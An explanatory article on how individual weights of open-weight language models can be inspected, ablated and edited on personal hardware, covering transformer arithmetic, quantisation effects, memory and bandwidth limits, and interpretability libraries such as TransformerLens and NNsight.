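# Inspecting and changing individual weights of open neural networks on personal hardware

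## What a weight is and what changing one means

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from a long list of trained numbers, called weights or, often, parameters. The weights multiply the signals that pass through the network from input to output. A large language model, a network that predicts the next piece of a text, has billions of them. Developers publish the weights of some models for anyone to download, whether or not they also release the training data and code. The download of such an open-weight model is mainly its checkpoint, the file or set of files that stores every weight at one point in time. A person who has the checkpoint can look up any weight, overwrite it, run the altered model and compare its behaviour with the original's. An ordinary personal computer has enough memory to do this with the smaller models.

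Much of the research that depends on this possibility belongs to mechanistic interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a preprint survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (November 2026), defines the field as the study of a network's weights and activations to learn how it computes its behaviour. An activation is a number that the network computes for a particular input, so it varies with the input. The weights stay as training left them until somebody changes them.

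### From one multiplication to a transformer

The basic operation is multiplying a vector by a matrix, y = Wx. The vector x is a list of input numbers. The matrix W is a grid of weights with one column for each input and one row for each output. Output i is the sum, over all inputs j, of input j times the weight in row i and column j. A single weight is therefore the strength of the connection from one input to one output, and it has no effect when that input is zero.

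Two such multiplications in a row would be equivalent to one, because the product of two matrices is another matrix. Networks therefore place a nonlinear function between them. The simplest common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the description of the transformer that most interpretability researchers now use. The text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an embedding matrix turns each token into a vector. This vector is the beginning of the residual stream, a running sum from which every layer takes its input and to which every layer adds its result. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each block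 of the transformer contains an attention layer and then a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. If h is the stream before the block, then

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next block. (Both lines leave out a normalisation step that rescales the stream before each layer.) After the last block an unembedding matrix turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a final function converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. One run of this whole computation is a forward pass.

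Attention layers move information between tokens. Each layer has several heads that work in parallel, and each head has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine how strongly one token draws on another. The value matrix determines what information passes between them, and the output matrix determines how that information is added to the residual stream.

The MLP works on the vector of each token separately. In its classical form it computes

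MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where σ is the nonlinear function and b₁ and b₂ are constants, known as biases. W₁ spreads the stream over a larger number of hidden units, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions, as Elhage and colleagues note. These units are the neurons. W₂, the down-projection, carries their activations back into the stream.

The down-projection W₂ has one column for each neuron. If neuron j has activation aⱼ, and wⱼ is column j, then the MLP adds a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ and so on to the stream, plus the bias. Column j is the direction of neuron j's contribution, and the activation scales it. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed reading this arithmetic as a kind of memory, in which each neuron's input weights are a key that matches some pattern in the text, and its output weights are a value that represents the tokens likely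 to follow that pattern.

Papers differ on the orientation of the matrices. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) writes the values as columns, as above, while *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) multiplies from the other side, so a neuron's output weights form a row. The computation is the same, but anyone who edits "column 512" needs to know which convention applies. Many recent models, including Llama 3, use a gated MLP, in which two input matrices together determine each activation, but their down-projections still have one column per neuron.

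### One changed weight and two inputs

A network with two inputs, two neurons and two outputs is small enough to compute by hand. In this example, the first matrix has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with ReLU after it and no biases. Neuron 1 is active when the first input is larger, and neuron 2 when the second is. The second matrix has rows (3, 1) and (0, 2). Its first column, (3, 0), contains the weights from neuron 1 to the two outputs, and its second column, (1, 2), contains the weights from neuron 2.

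For input A = (2, 1) the first matrix gives 2 − 1 = 1 and −2 + 1 = −1. ReLU turns these into the activations (1, 0), and the output is 1 × (3, 0) + 0 × (1, 2) = (3, 0). For input B = (1, 3) the first matrix gives −2 and 2, the activations are (0, 2), and the output is 2 × (1, 2) = (2, 4). Now suppose someone changes the top left weight of the second matrix from 3 to 5.

| Input | Activations | Output before the edit | Output after the edit |
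|---|---|---|---|
| A = (2, 1) | (1, 0) | (3, 0) | (5, 0) |
| B = (1, 3) | (0, 2) | (2, 4) | (2, 4) |

The edit changes the output for A but not for B, because neuron 1 has an activation of 0 on B. The edit is still present in every run. A third input, (4, 1), gives neuron 1 an activation of 3, and the network's output for it changes from (9, 0) to (15, 0). In general, the output shifts by the change in the weight times the neuron's activation. In a transformer, this holds only at the edited layer, and every later layer transforms the shift further.

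A researcher could also get (5, 0) for input A without changing any weight, by raising the activation of neuron 1 from 1 to 5/3 during the run. This is an activation change, and the next run would start from the unaltered network. Naganna and colleagues used activation changes to study why models solve an arithmetic problem in one format but fail in another. They gave three Llama base models the same problems as symbols, as Python code and as word problems, and located neurons that mattered for the arithmetic in all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format and failed in another, they copied the activations of these shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one, at the last token only. For addition and subtraction, this corrected more than 97% of the wrong answers. The weights were identical in both runs, so they conclude that the failures came from the activation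 states of one shared mechanism and not from separate mechanisms for each format.

No single weight edit could reproduce that repair, because the copied activations came from a successful run on the same sum and differ for every sum. But some activation changes do have an exact equivalent in the weights. Holding a neuron at zero in every run is the same as setting its column of the down-projection to zero. Holding it at another constant c is the same as zeroing the column and adding c times the old column to the bias.

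### Kinds of edit

Ablation sets a weight, a neuron or a larger component to zero, or to a neutral value, so researchers can see what depends on it. In the small network, ablating neuron 1 changes the output for A to (0, 0) and leaves the output for B unchanged. Zero can be an unusual input for later layers if the neuron's activation is normally near 5. For this reason, Naganna and colleagues replaced activations with averages from a separate set of problems when they tested which neurons the models needed. If an ablation has no effect, that is only weak evidence that the component does nothing, because other components can compensate for its loss. Barez and colleagues list this "hydra effect" among the reasons that knowing where a behaviour arises may not be enough to control it.

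Scaling multiplies a weight or a column by a factor. A factor of 0 is an ablation, 2 doubles the contribution, and a negative factor reverses its sign.

A rank-one edit adds to a matrix the product of one column vector u and one row vector v, so that W becomes W + uvᵀ. For an input x, the matrix's new output is Wx + u(v·x). The number v·x measures how far the input points along v, and the output moves along u by that amount. For example, adding such a product to the first matrix of the small network, with u = (0.2, 0.2) and v = (3, −1), changes the rows to (1.6, −1.2) and (−0.4, 0.8), so all four weights are different. For B, v·x is 3 − 3 = 0 and the network's output remains exactly (2, 4). For A, v·x is 5, the activations become (2, 0) and the network's output doubles to (6, 0). The number of weights an edit changes is thus a poor measure of its effect on behaviour, which depends on how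 much v overlaps with the inputs the matrix receives. Side effects occur when inputs overlap with v by accident. Changing one weight is also a rank-one edit, as is removing one neuron's column.

Fine-tuning changes weights by further training. A person supplies examples and a loss, which measures how badly the model does on them, but doesn't choose the individual weight values. The computer calculates the gradient, which is how fast the loss changes as each weight changes, and moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many times. In full fine-tuning, nearly every weight may change a little. LoRA, a variant that needs less computing power and memory, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to the matrices, equivalent to a sum of a few rank-one edits.

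Whatever the method, the researcher needs to know what else the edit has altered, and two measures are standard. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. It is the exponential of the negative average log probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Because perplexity is an average over a whole text, it will rise noticeably if an edit wrecks the model but may barely change if the edit corrupts a single fact.

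KL divergence compares two sets of probabilities, here the original model's, p, and the edited model's, q. It is the sum over all possible next tokens of p × log(p/q). If the original model gave two tokens 50% each and the edited one gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.51 with natural logarithms. Zero means the two models agree exactly. KL divergence registers any shift in the probabilities, including one that improves the prediction, so it is the better test of whether an edit has left unrelated behaviour alone.

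### Levels of access

People who use a model through a company's website cannot do most of this. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) borrows three terms for levels of access from software testing. With black-box access, a user can only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities or activations. White-box access covers the whole system, including weights and gradients, and allows fine-tuning.

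| Available to the researcher | What it permits | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Queries, test sets, attacks written by hand | How often does the model fail on these inputs? |
| Activations | Reading and replacing values during a run | Which neurons are active while the model adds two numbers, and does it need them? |
| Weights | Inspection without any input, permanent edits | What does this connection contribute, and what happens on all inputs if it goes? |
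| Gradients | Fine-tuning, ranking weights by their influence | Which of the billions of weights would move this output most? |

Researchers apply the access labels differently. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count fine-tuning on one's own data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues reserve it for white-box access or something very close to it. The difference is understandable, because a company can offer fine-tuning through an interface without releasing any weights. It is safer to ask which quantities a researcher can read and which they can change than to rely on the labels.

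Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can compute its activations and gradients with sufficient hardware, without needing the developer's permission for each experiment. The same access lets people remove the model's safeguards. The download may not include the training data, code, documentation or results of internal tests. Casper and colleagues call access to these materials "outside-the-box access". Without the training data, it is difficult to find out why a weight has its value, even when its effect is clear.

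### Why the numbers resist reading

One obstacle is the number of weights. A person reading one per second, day and night, would need about 250 years to read a model of eight billion weights. A more serious obstacle is that the weights come with no explanation of what they mean, and researchers who looked for the meaning of single neurons often found several. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, a November 2026 preprint, describes two cases from the image classifier ResNet50. One neuron was highly active for lipstick and for wild boars. Another was active for clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground. Neurons in language models were no easier to interpret. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4 wrote short explanations for about 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an early language model, and only 5,203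 of them, under 2%, captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity. That figure depends on the explainer as well as on the neurons, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, where a feature is a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to some concept. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses the smallest case, two features sharing one dimension. The network can store the first feature as a positive number and the second as a negative one. If the first has the value 3 and the second is absent, the stored number is 3, and a ReLU recovers it correctly. If the first is 3 and the second is 2, the stored number is 1 and both readings are wrong. The scheme works well when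 the two features rarely occur together, and recovery approaches perfect as the features become rarer. A purely linear readout does much worse, leaving at least half of the variance of each feature unexplained. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a great many directions that overlap only slightly, and a single neuron will then take part in many of them.

It is still a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress. Shi and colleagues point out that neurons can look polysemantic without any crowding, because the directions of the features do not line up with the neurons. A neuron that is active for both a river bank and a savings bank may also be responding only to the word "bank". *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) attributes most of the sharing that standard metrics detect to word forms of this kind. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable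 as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) takes a more optimistic view of neurons, as its title states. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that re-expresses activations as combinations of a few directions out of a large learned set. One clear advantage of studying neurons is that the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which makes the neuron a real unit of the computation. The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no such status. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the whole stream, adjust every matrix to match, and get the same behaviour from entirely different numbers.

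Conversely, one function can involve many neurons. In their arithmetic experiments, Naganna and colleagues found the most overlap among the three formats when they kept the top 50 to 100 neurons in each of the later layers. Earlier work had described such neurons as a "bag of heuristics". One is active when a result falls within a certain range, another when it has a certain remainder, and another when both operands are equal. Some neurons take part in several heuristics. The sum of their outputs gives the answer, so inspecting any one of these columns would not reveal addition.

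Even a complete table of neurons and their purposes would not carry over from one model to the next. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang et al., 2026) lists changes to the weights that leave a network's function unchanged. If someone swaps two neurons in a layer, together with their input and output weights, every output stays the same, so a neuron's position in its layer carries no information. Ten neurons allow more than 3.6 million equivalent orderings. With ReLU, the size of a weight is also partly arbitrary. In the small network above, one can double the first row of the first matrix to (2, −2) and halve the first column of the second to (1.5, 0) without changing any output. A weight's size therefore doesn't reliably show how much it matters, so researchers estimate how much an output would change if the weight did.

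## Fitting an open model on a personal computer

An estimate of that kind requires running the model at least once, with its weights in memory. The memory they need is the number of weights multiplied by the bytes per weight. Qwen3.8-27B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2026, has about 27 billion weights. Alibaba publishes them in bfloat16, a format that uses 16 bits, or two bytes, per number, so they take up 27 billion × 2 bytes = 54 GB. The RTX 5090, Nvidia's top consumer graphics card, has only 32 GB of memory.

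Quantisation makes a model smaller by storing each weight less precisely, with fewer bits. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per weight, the same 27 billion weights take up 13.5 GB and fit on the card.

### Weights and context

Published requirements are somewhat higher than this calculation gives. The guide *Qwen3.8* from Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed versions of open models, lists the total memory each version of the 27B model needs.

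| Bits per weight | Weights alone, by arithmetic | Memory needed, according to Unsloth |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 54 GB | 56 GB |
| 8 | 27 GB | 31 GB |
| 6 | 20.3 GB | 23–26 GB |
| 4 | 13.5 GB | 16–19 GB |
| 3 | 10.1 GB | 12–14 GB |
| 2 | 6.8 GB | 9–11 GB |
| 1 | 3.4 GB | 7–8 GB |

At 1 bit, the actual requirement is about double the calculated one, because a "1-bit" or "4-bit" file does not store everything at that width. The file size is therefore a better guide than the label. FriendliAI, a company that hosts models, lists a 4-bit version of 18.7 GB that keeps the embedding matrix, the unembedding matrix, the image-processing part and a few smaller parts in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. According to the model card from Qwen, Alibaba's research team, the model has a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens and a residual stream of 5,120 dimensions, so the embedding and unembedding matrices have 1.27 billion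 weights each. Together they take 5.1 GB instead of the 1.3 GB they would take at 4 bits, which explains most of the excess. Another 4-bit version, Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-27B-NVFP4*, has a main file of 22.6 GB.

The text itself also needs memory. For every token, an attention layer computes a key vector and a value vector, and programs keep these for later tokens so as not to compute them again. The store is known as the KV cache. Only 16 of the 64 layers in Qwen3.8-27B use ordinary attention, each with 4 key-value heads of 256 dimensions. One token therefore adds

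16 layers × 4 heads × 256 dimensions × 2 vectors × 2 bytes = 65,536 bytes.

At the model's full context of 262,144 tokens, the cache reaches 17.2 GB, about the size of a typical 4-bit file. Only 16 of the model's 64 layers use ordinary attention, whose cache grows with the context. The other 48 use a form of linear attention that keeps a summary of fixed size. If all 64 layers used ordinary attention, the cache would grow to about 69 GB.

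The effect is clear on older cards with 24 GB. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* describes tests on an RTX 4090 and an RTX 3090 with a 4-bit file of about 17 GB. Even with an 8-bit cache, the longest context that fit was about 112,000 tokens. By the formula above, that cache takes 3.7 GB, which leaves about 3 GB for everything else in memory. This limit hardly affects experiments on short prompts, since 500 tokens need only 33 MB.

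Qwen3.5-0.8B is a much smaller model of the same family, which Qwen recommends for prototyping and research. *A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) puts its exact size at 873 million weights, which take up 1.75 GB at 16 bits each or 0.44 GB at 4 bits. It has six layers of ordinary attention with two key-value heads each, so each token takes 12,288 bytes and the full context takes 3.2 GB, nearly twice as much as the 16-bit weights. An ordinary laptop can hold this model even at 32 bits per weight (3.5 GB).

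### Why bandwidth sets the speed

A language model normally produces one token per forward pass, and each pass uses every weight, so the processor must read the whole model from memory for every token. Engadget's *What hardware does your PC need to run a local AI model?* explains that speed therefore depends far more on memory bandwidth, the amount of data that memory delivers per second, than on processing power. Bandwidth divided by the model's file size gives an approximate upper limit on tokens per second.

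Sleeping Robots' *Qwen 3.8 27B on Strix Halo*, a post on a personal blog, reports a test in which the speed came close to this limit. The test used a PC with AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395 processor and 128 GB of unified memory, which the main processor and the graphics unit share. The memory delivers about 218 GB per second and the model file was 22 GB, so the limit was 218 / 22 = 9.9 tokens per second, and the measured speed was 9.6. Multi-token prediction raised the speed to 18. In this method, a small extra part of the model drafts the next few tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass, so one reading of the weights can yield several tokens. Drafting five tokens at a time was slower than drafting two, probably because the main model rejected more of them.

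The next table adds results from Tom's Hardware, TerminalBytes' *Run Qwen3.8 27B locally* (2026), and AMD (2026). TerminalBytes is another personal blog, and AMD's figures are a vendor's best cases.

| Machine | Tokens per second | With multi-token prediction | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX 5090, 32 GB | 20 with the program vLLM, almost three times that with SGLang | – | Tom's Hardware |
| Two RTX 5090s, 64 GB | 70–80 | 100–110 | Tom's Hardware |
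| Radeon AI PRO R9700, 32 GB | – | up to 51.8 | AMD |
| Mac Studio M3 Ultra, 256 GB | 14 | – | TerminalBytes |
| Ryzen AI Max+ 395, 128 GB | 9.6 | 18; up to 24.5 in AMD's test | Sleeping Robots, AMD |

The RTX 5090's memory delivers 1.8 TB per second, enough to read a 22 GB file about 80 times per second, so 20 tokens per second is a poor result. Software must cause much of the shortfall, because a different program on the same card was almost three times as fast. Tom's Hardware waited roughly 30 minutes for the first token at very long contexts with llama.cpp, the program that many hobbyists use. The RTX 4090 had the same problem but the older RTX 3090 did not, which suggests a bug. vLLM needed 64 GB of disk space as extra memory to load the model, on top of the test machine's 64 GB of main memory.

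Other testers had similar trouble. On the Mac, older builds of llama.cpp rejected the file because they did not recognise the model's architecture. The previous model, Qwen3.6-27B, ran at 28.6 tokens per second on the same Mac with a file of the same size, and TerminalBytes blames the new model's slower speed on immature code for its new attention design. On the Ryzen PC, prompt reading slowed from 24 to 5 tokens per second with one of the two graphics drivers when multi-token prediction was on.

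These speeds are fine for conversation, since five to ten tokens per second keeps up with most readers. But an experiment may need thousands of answers, and a reasoning model writes a lot before each one. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, ran a 17 GB version of Qwen 3.8 27B on a MacBook Pro and on Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop machine with unified memory. One drawing took 21 minutes and 22,276 tokens of reasoning at the default setting, but 137 seconds with reasoning off (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*). At 21 minutes each, five hundred requests run one after the other would take more than a week.

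Prices also limit what people can do at home. Tom's Hardware values its machine with two RTX 5090s at over $13,000 and a DGX Spark at about $5,000, though Nvidia sold the Spark for $3,999 in 2025. Engadget cites $434 for 32 GB of ordinary DDR5 memory. Spending more on memory capacity does not always make a machine faster. In HotHardware's *Ryzen AI Halo Review*, AMD's machine and the DGX Spark performed about the same, as their similar bandwidth would suggest.

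### Models that use a fraction of their weights

Some models need less memory bandwidth because they use only some of their weights for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer has many MLPs, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has 21 billion weights but uses 3.6 billion per token, and Engadget cites a test in which it reached 205 tokens per second on an RTX 5090. On the Ryzen PC, Sleeping Robots got about 33 tokens per second from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion weights at a time. All the experts still have to be in memory, because the next token may go to different ones. The 4-bit gpt-oss-20b takes up 14 GB, nearly all the memory of a 16 GB PC.

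The gain is smaller than the share of active weights would suggest, because the weights are then no longer the only bottleneck. Tom's Hardware's *Exploring Apple Silicon's local AI performance with the Mac Studio* compares a Mac with a bandwidth of 546 GB per second to two machines with half as much. On a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, the Mac was 1.8 and 2.26 times as fast as the other two. On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, it was only 25% faster.

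Experts also complicate weight editing. Changing a weight in one expert affects only the tokens that the router sends to that expert, so a test on prompts that never use it would show no effect.

The largest open models are far too big for any personal computer at full precision. Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion weights, uses 95 billion of them per token, and takes up 4.9 TB, according to Unsloth. The smallest 1-bit version is 397 GB and needs at least 450 GB of memory. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up roughly 1.4 TB in the form Engadget describes and would barely fit on a data-centre server with eight graphics processors.

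### What research needs beyond chat

Chatting with a model requires only forward passes, but many ways of finding important weights also require gradients, one per weight. At 16 bits, the gradients for all of Qwen3.8-27B take another 54 GB, bringing the total for weights and gradients to 108 GB. Quantising the weights does not shrink the gradients.

Activations take additional memory. A computer needs the activations from the forward pass to calculate gradients backwards from the output, whereas a chat program can discard them layer by layer. Qwen3.8-27B has 17,408 neurons in each of its 64 layers. At 16 bits, their activations alone take 2.2 MB per token, or 2.2 GB for a text of 1,000 tokens, and other intermediate values add to this. Programs can save memory by storing only some of the activations and recomputing the rest, but this makes them slower.

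Full fine-tuning needs the most memory. AdamW, the usual training algorithm, keeps two running averages for each weight. If the weight, its gradient and both averages are all 32-bit numbers, each weight takes 16 bytes. The total is 432 GB for the 27B model and 14 GB for Qwen3.5-0.8B, not counting activations. A graphics card with 24 GB can therefore train every weight of the small model on short texts.

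A researcher who wants to study one matrix needs gradients for that matrix only. A down-projection in Qwen3.8-27B has 5,120 × 17,408 = 89 million weights, so its gradients take 178 MB instead of the 54 GB needed for the whole model. In the small model, the down-projection has 3.7 million weights and its gradients take about 7 MB. The backward calculation can also stop at the chosen layer, so the program does not need to keep the activations of earlier layers. The researcher can score the whole model in the same way, one matrix at a time, by repeating the passes and keeping only the highest scores from each matrix.

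The forward pass still needs all the weights. When they don't fit on the graphics card, the program can keep some in main memory or on disk and load each layer when it is needed, which is called offloading. This makes chat very slow, because the program has to load the weights again for each new token. Offloading is much more practical for this kind of research, because a forward pass processes all the tokens of a prompt together and needs each layer only once. A disk that reads 5 GB per second can supply the 54 GB of the 27B model in about 11 seconds, or about 22 seconds in total if a backward pass follows. At that rate, generating a 1,000-token answer would take about three hours, while scoring one short prompt takes well under a minute.

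The remaining option is to rent a graphics processor by the hour. Syed's preprint of November 2026, on small edits that stop Qwen3.5-0.8B from reasoning in loops, is unusual in reporting the full cost. The rented processors included Nvidia's A100 with 80 GB of memory. Syed ran 64 batches of about 4,096 tokens through the model and added up the size of each weight's gradient in 150 matrices across all layers. Syed then trained only the weights with the largest totals, between 140 and 139,750 of them, which took two to nine minutes per run. The model took 57.6 minutes to write the training examples. The whole project cost about $49, including failed and unrelated runs. About $30 went to the main study and $19 to a comparison that needed very long answers. Some planned runs stopped when the first $30 of credit ran out.

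### Edits that disappear in rounding

An edit must also be large enough not to be lost to rounding in the checkpoint's number format. Bfloat16 has only eight significant bits, a little over two decimal digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) gives the gap between neighbouring values as 2^(e−7) for weights whose size is between 2^e and 2^(e+1). For example, 0.02 lies between 2^−6 and 2^−5, so the gap there is 2^−13, or about 0.00012.

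The available value closest to 0.02 is 0.0200195, and the next one up is 0.0201416. If someone adds 0.00005 to the first, the sum rounds back to it and the saved weight doesn't change. Adding 0.0001 is enough to round up to the next value, so the weight changes by the full gap of about 0.00012. The gap grows with the size of the weight, so larger weights need larger changes.

This matters most when an edit consists of many small steps. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (Singh, 2026), an October preprint, examines the training of models that control robots. A change smaller than 1/512 of a bfloat16 weight always vanishes, and one of up to 1/256 vanishes for some weights. In 9 of 12 open codebases, a default or documented recipe stores trainable weights in bfloat16 with no 32-bit copy. In Singh's own runs without such a copy, rounding erased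 at least 79% of the updates to bfloat16 weights at every check. One model trained this way succeeded at 89.0% of its simulated tasks, compared with 97.7% when trained with 32-bit weights. With training steps ten times smaller, the figures were 5.1% and 80.9%, although both versions were then undertrained. In both cases, the software reported no error and the training loss kept falling.

If a 32-bit copy exists, small updates accumulate in it until they are large enough to change the 16-bit value. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (preprint, October 2026) found that only 0.4–0.5% of the 16-bit weights of a 1.7-billion-weight model changed at each training step. Rounding can also mislead someone who compares two published checkpoints to learn what training did. *What a Weight Update Buys* (preprint, October 2026) reports that 48% of the weights in a one-billion-weight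 model were identical in both checkpoints, as were 26–79% in several models of seven to eight billion weights. Some of those weights may have moved by less than half the gap between adjacent 16-bit values.

The remedy is to make the edit in 32 bits, round once at the end, and count how many weights in the saved file differ from the original. When Syed did this, 1,397 of 1,398 edited weights still differed after rounding, as did 138,772 of 139,750 in a larger edit. Rounding can erase more of an edit that spreads a small change over a whole matrix, as many rank-one edits do.

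### Weights that share a scale

Files with 4-bit weights are harder to edit. Four bits can distinguish only 16 levels, so the format divides the weights into blocks and stores a scale for each block. Each weight's value is its level multiplied by its block's scale. FriendliAI lists a 4-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B with blocks of 128 weights.

In a simple format with whole-number levels from −8 to 7, a block with a scale of 0.01 stores a weight of 0.02 as level 2. The nearest other values are 0.01 and 0.03, a gap about 80 times wider than in bfloat16, so changing the weight from 0.02 to 0.023 has no effect. Raising one weight in the block to 0.14 requires doubling the scale to 0.02, because the highest level only reaches 0.07 at the old scale. Another weight of 0.03 in the block then has no exact level and becomes 0.02 or 0.04, so an edit to one weight can alter up to 127 others. Actual formats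 have refinements, such as an offset for each block, but the weights in a block still depend on shared numbers. Setting a weight to zero is easier, provided that zero is one of the levels.

It is therefore better to edit the 16-bit weights and quantise the result afterwards, though quantisation can still undo a small edit. On FriendliAI's page, the uploader reports the average error from quantising a sample of matrices, relative to the size of the weights, as 2.6% in an 8-bit version and 9.5% and 11.8% in two 4-bit versions. An edit that changes a matrix by 1% is smaller than any of these errors, so its effect needs to be tested again after quantisation.

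### Whether findings on a quantised copy hold

Quantisation damages some abilities more than others. TerminalBytes tried a 1-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B, a 6.7 GB file. It correctly named Canberra as the capital of Australia and explained that the choice was a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne. When asked for a one-line command, it produced one that worked, then went through alternatives for 400 tokens without settling on an answer. This was one person's trial with a few questions, but a researcher who studied hesitation or looping in such a copy could easily be studying effects of the compression rather than the original model's behaviour.

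There is more systematic evidence on the effects of milder compression. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) compared 4-bit and 8-bit versions of several models with the 16-bit originals. Accuracy usually fell by 1–4%, but some drops were much larger. Llama-2-7B lost 14% on a test of toxic language at 4 bits, and Phi-2 lost 17% on film reviews at 8 bits, even though 8 bits is supposed to be the safer setting.

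Singh and Sajjad also examined the first, middle and last blocks of the models. Quantisation hardly changed the share of neurons that were never noticeably active. The number of neurons with a strong influence on the answer changed more, falling from 1,487 to 1,113 in Mistral-7B at 4 bits but rising from 966 to 1,104 in Phi-2. They saw no drastic change that would discourage the use of quantisation. That conclusion is reasonable for someone who wants to use a model, but it is weaker support for someone who wants to identify the neurons responsible for an answer, because two versions can have similar numbers of influential neurons without having the same ones.

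*Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (2026) tested five image classifiers and found that explanations of their decisions often deteriorated more than their accuracy did, which is another reason for caution. For one classifier at 4 bits, a standard method of explanation failed completely. None of the five was a transformer, so the result may not apply to language models.

A result from a quantised copy is thus best treated as provisional. The copy is good enough for finding candidate weights on a machine that cannot hold the original in memory, and the important comparison can then be run on the 16-bit weights. That comparison may need only a few forward passes, which is feasible even if the weights have to be read from disk. With a model the size of Qwen3.5-0.8B, the whole study can use the original.

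## Software for reading and changing weights

Many people run open models at home with Ollama or LM Studio. These programs work well for chat but offer little access to the model's internals, even though the weights are on the user's disk.

According to Ollama's reference page *Generate a chat message*, a reply contains the model's text, any separate reasoning, requests to use tools, and timings. On request, it also includes log probabilities for the tokens the model wrote and for the most likely alternatives. Ollama's older *API* reference has functions to create, copy and delete whole models but none to read a tensor (a vector, matrix or larger grid of numbers). LM Studio's *REST API v0* covers chat, text completion, information about models, and embeddings, which are vectors that represent a text. The embeddings in its example come from a separate embedding model, so they would provide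 no information about the chat model. LM Studio now recommends a newer version of the interface, which adds stored conversations and functions to load and unload models.

The restriction comes from these interfaces, since the underlying software has access to every number. LM Studio runs models through llama.cpp or, on Apple machines, Apple's MLX. llama.cpp includes an example program for developers that prints each operation in a run and its data, which lets them read activations but not change them.

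### Libraries that give full access

Researchers usually load the checkpoint with PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, and Transformers, a collection of model code from the company Hugging Face. A program can then print or overwrite each matrix as a named tensor, and PyTorch can calculate gradients for it. Transformers adds new models quickly. Version 5.22.0, from 29 October 2026, added the trillion-weight Mistral Large 4, according to Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

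Reading or changing activations takes an extra step because a forward pass normally discards most of them. PyTorch lets the user attach a hook, a function that runs whenever the forward pass reaches a chosen part of the network. The hook receives the numbers that enter or leave that part and can save or replace them. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with Llama-3.1-8B and the prompt "The truth is the". A six-line hook before one down-projection sets three neurons to 10 at the last token, and the model continues with "lie".

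In plain Transformers code, different models use different names for the same part. TransformerLens, a library that Neel Nanda created for interpretability research, gives these parts uniform names. Up to version 2, its developers had to rebuild every architecture in the library's own code, and support lagged behind new model releases. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) describes a new design that keeps Hugging Face's implementation and adds the uniform names and hooks on top. Version 3.0 launched in April 2026 with support for 48 architectures and about 9,000 models, and according to the project page, TransformerLens now supports more than 50 architectures.

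The new design also removes a source of error for people who edit weights. Older versions altered the weights while loading them, in ways listed in the TransformerLens migration guide. One alteration, folding, multiplies the scaling factors of a normalisation step into the matrix that follows. If the factor for one dimension is 1.5 and a weight that reads this dimension is 0.02, the folded weight is 0.03. The model's outputs stay the same, but anyone who copied 0.03 back into the original checkpoint would apply the factor twice. Version 3 keeps the original weights unless the user asks for the old processing. At its release, it had only rough support for hybrid architectures, such as the Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8 models, which use two types of attention. Support for loading quantised models and for splitting a model across several processors was also unfinished.

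With NNsight, the user writes ordinary Python inside a marked block, and the library runs each instruction when the forward pass reaches the part of the model it refers to. The "lie" example takes three lines this way. An instruction cannot use a value from a later layer to change an earlier layer in the same run, because the later value does not exist yet. Version 0.8.4, from November 2026, works with any PyTorch network, even one as small as the two-neuron example above. It can compute gradients with respect to internal values and has a function for persistent edits.

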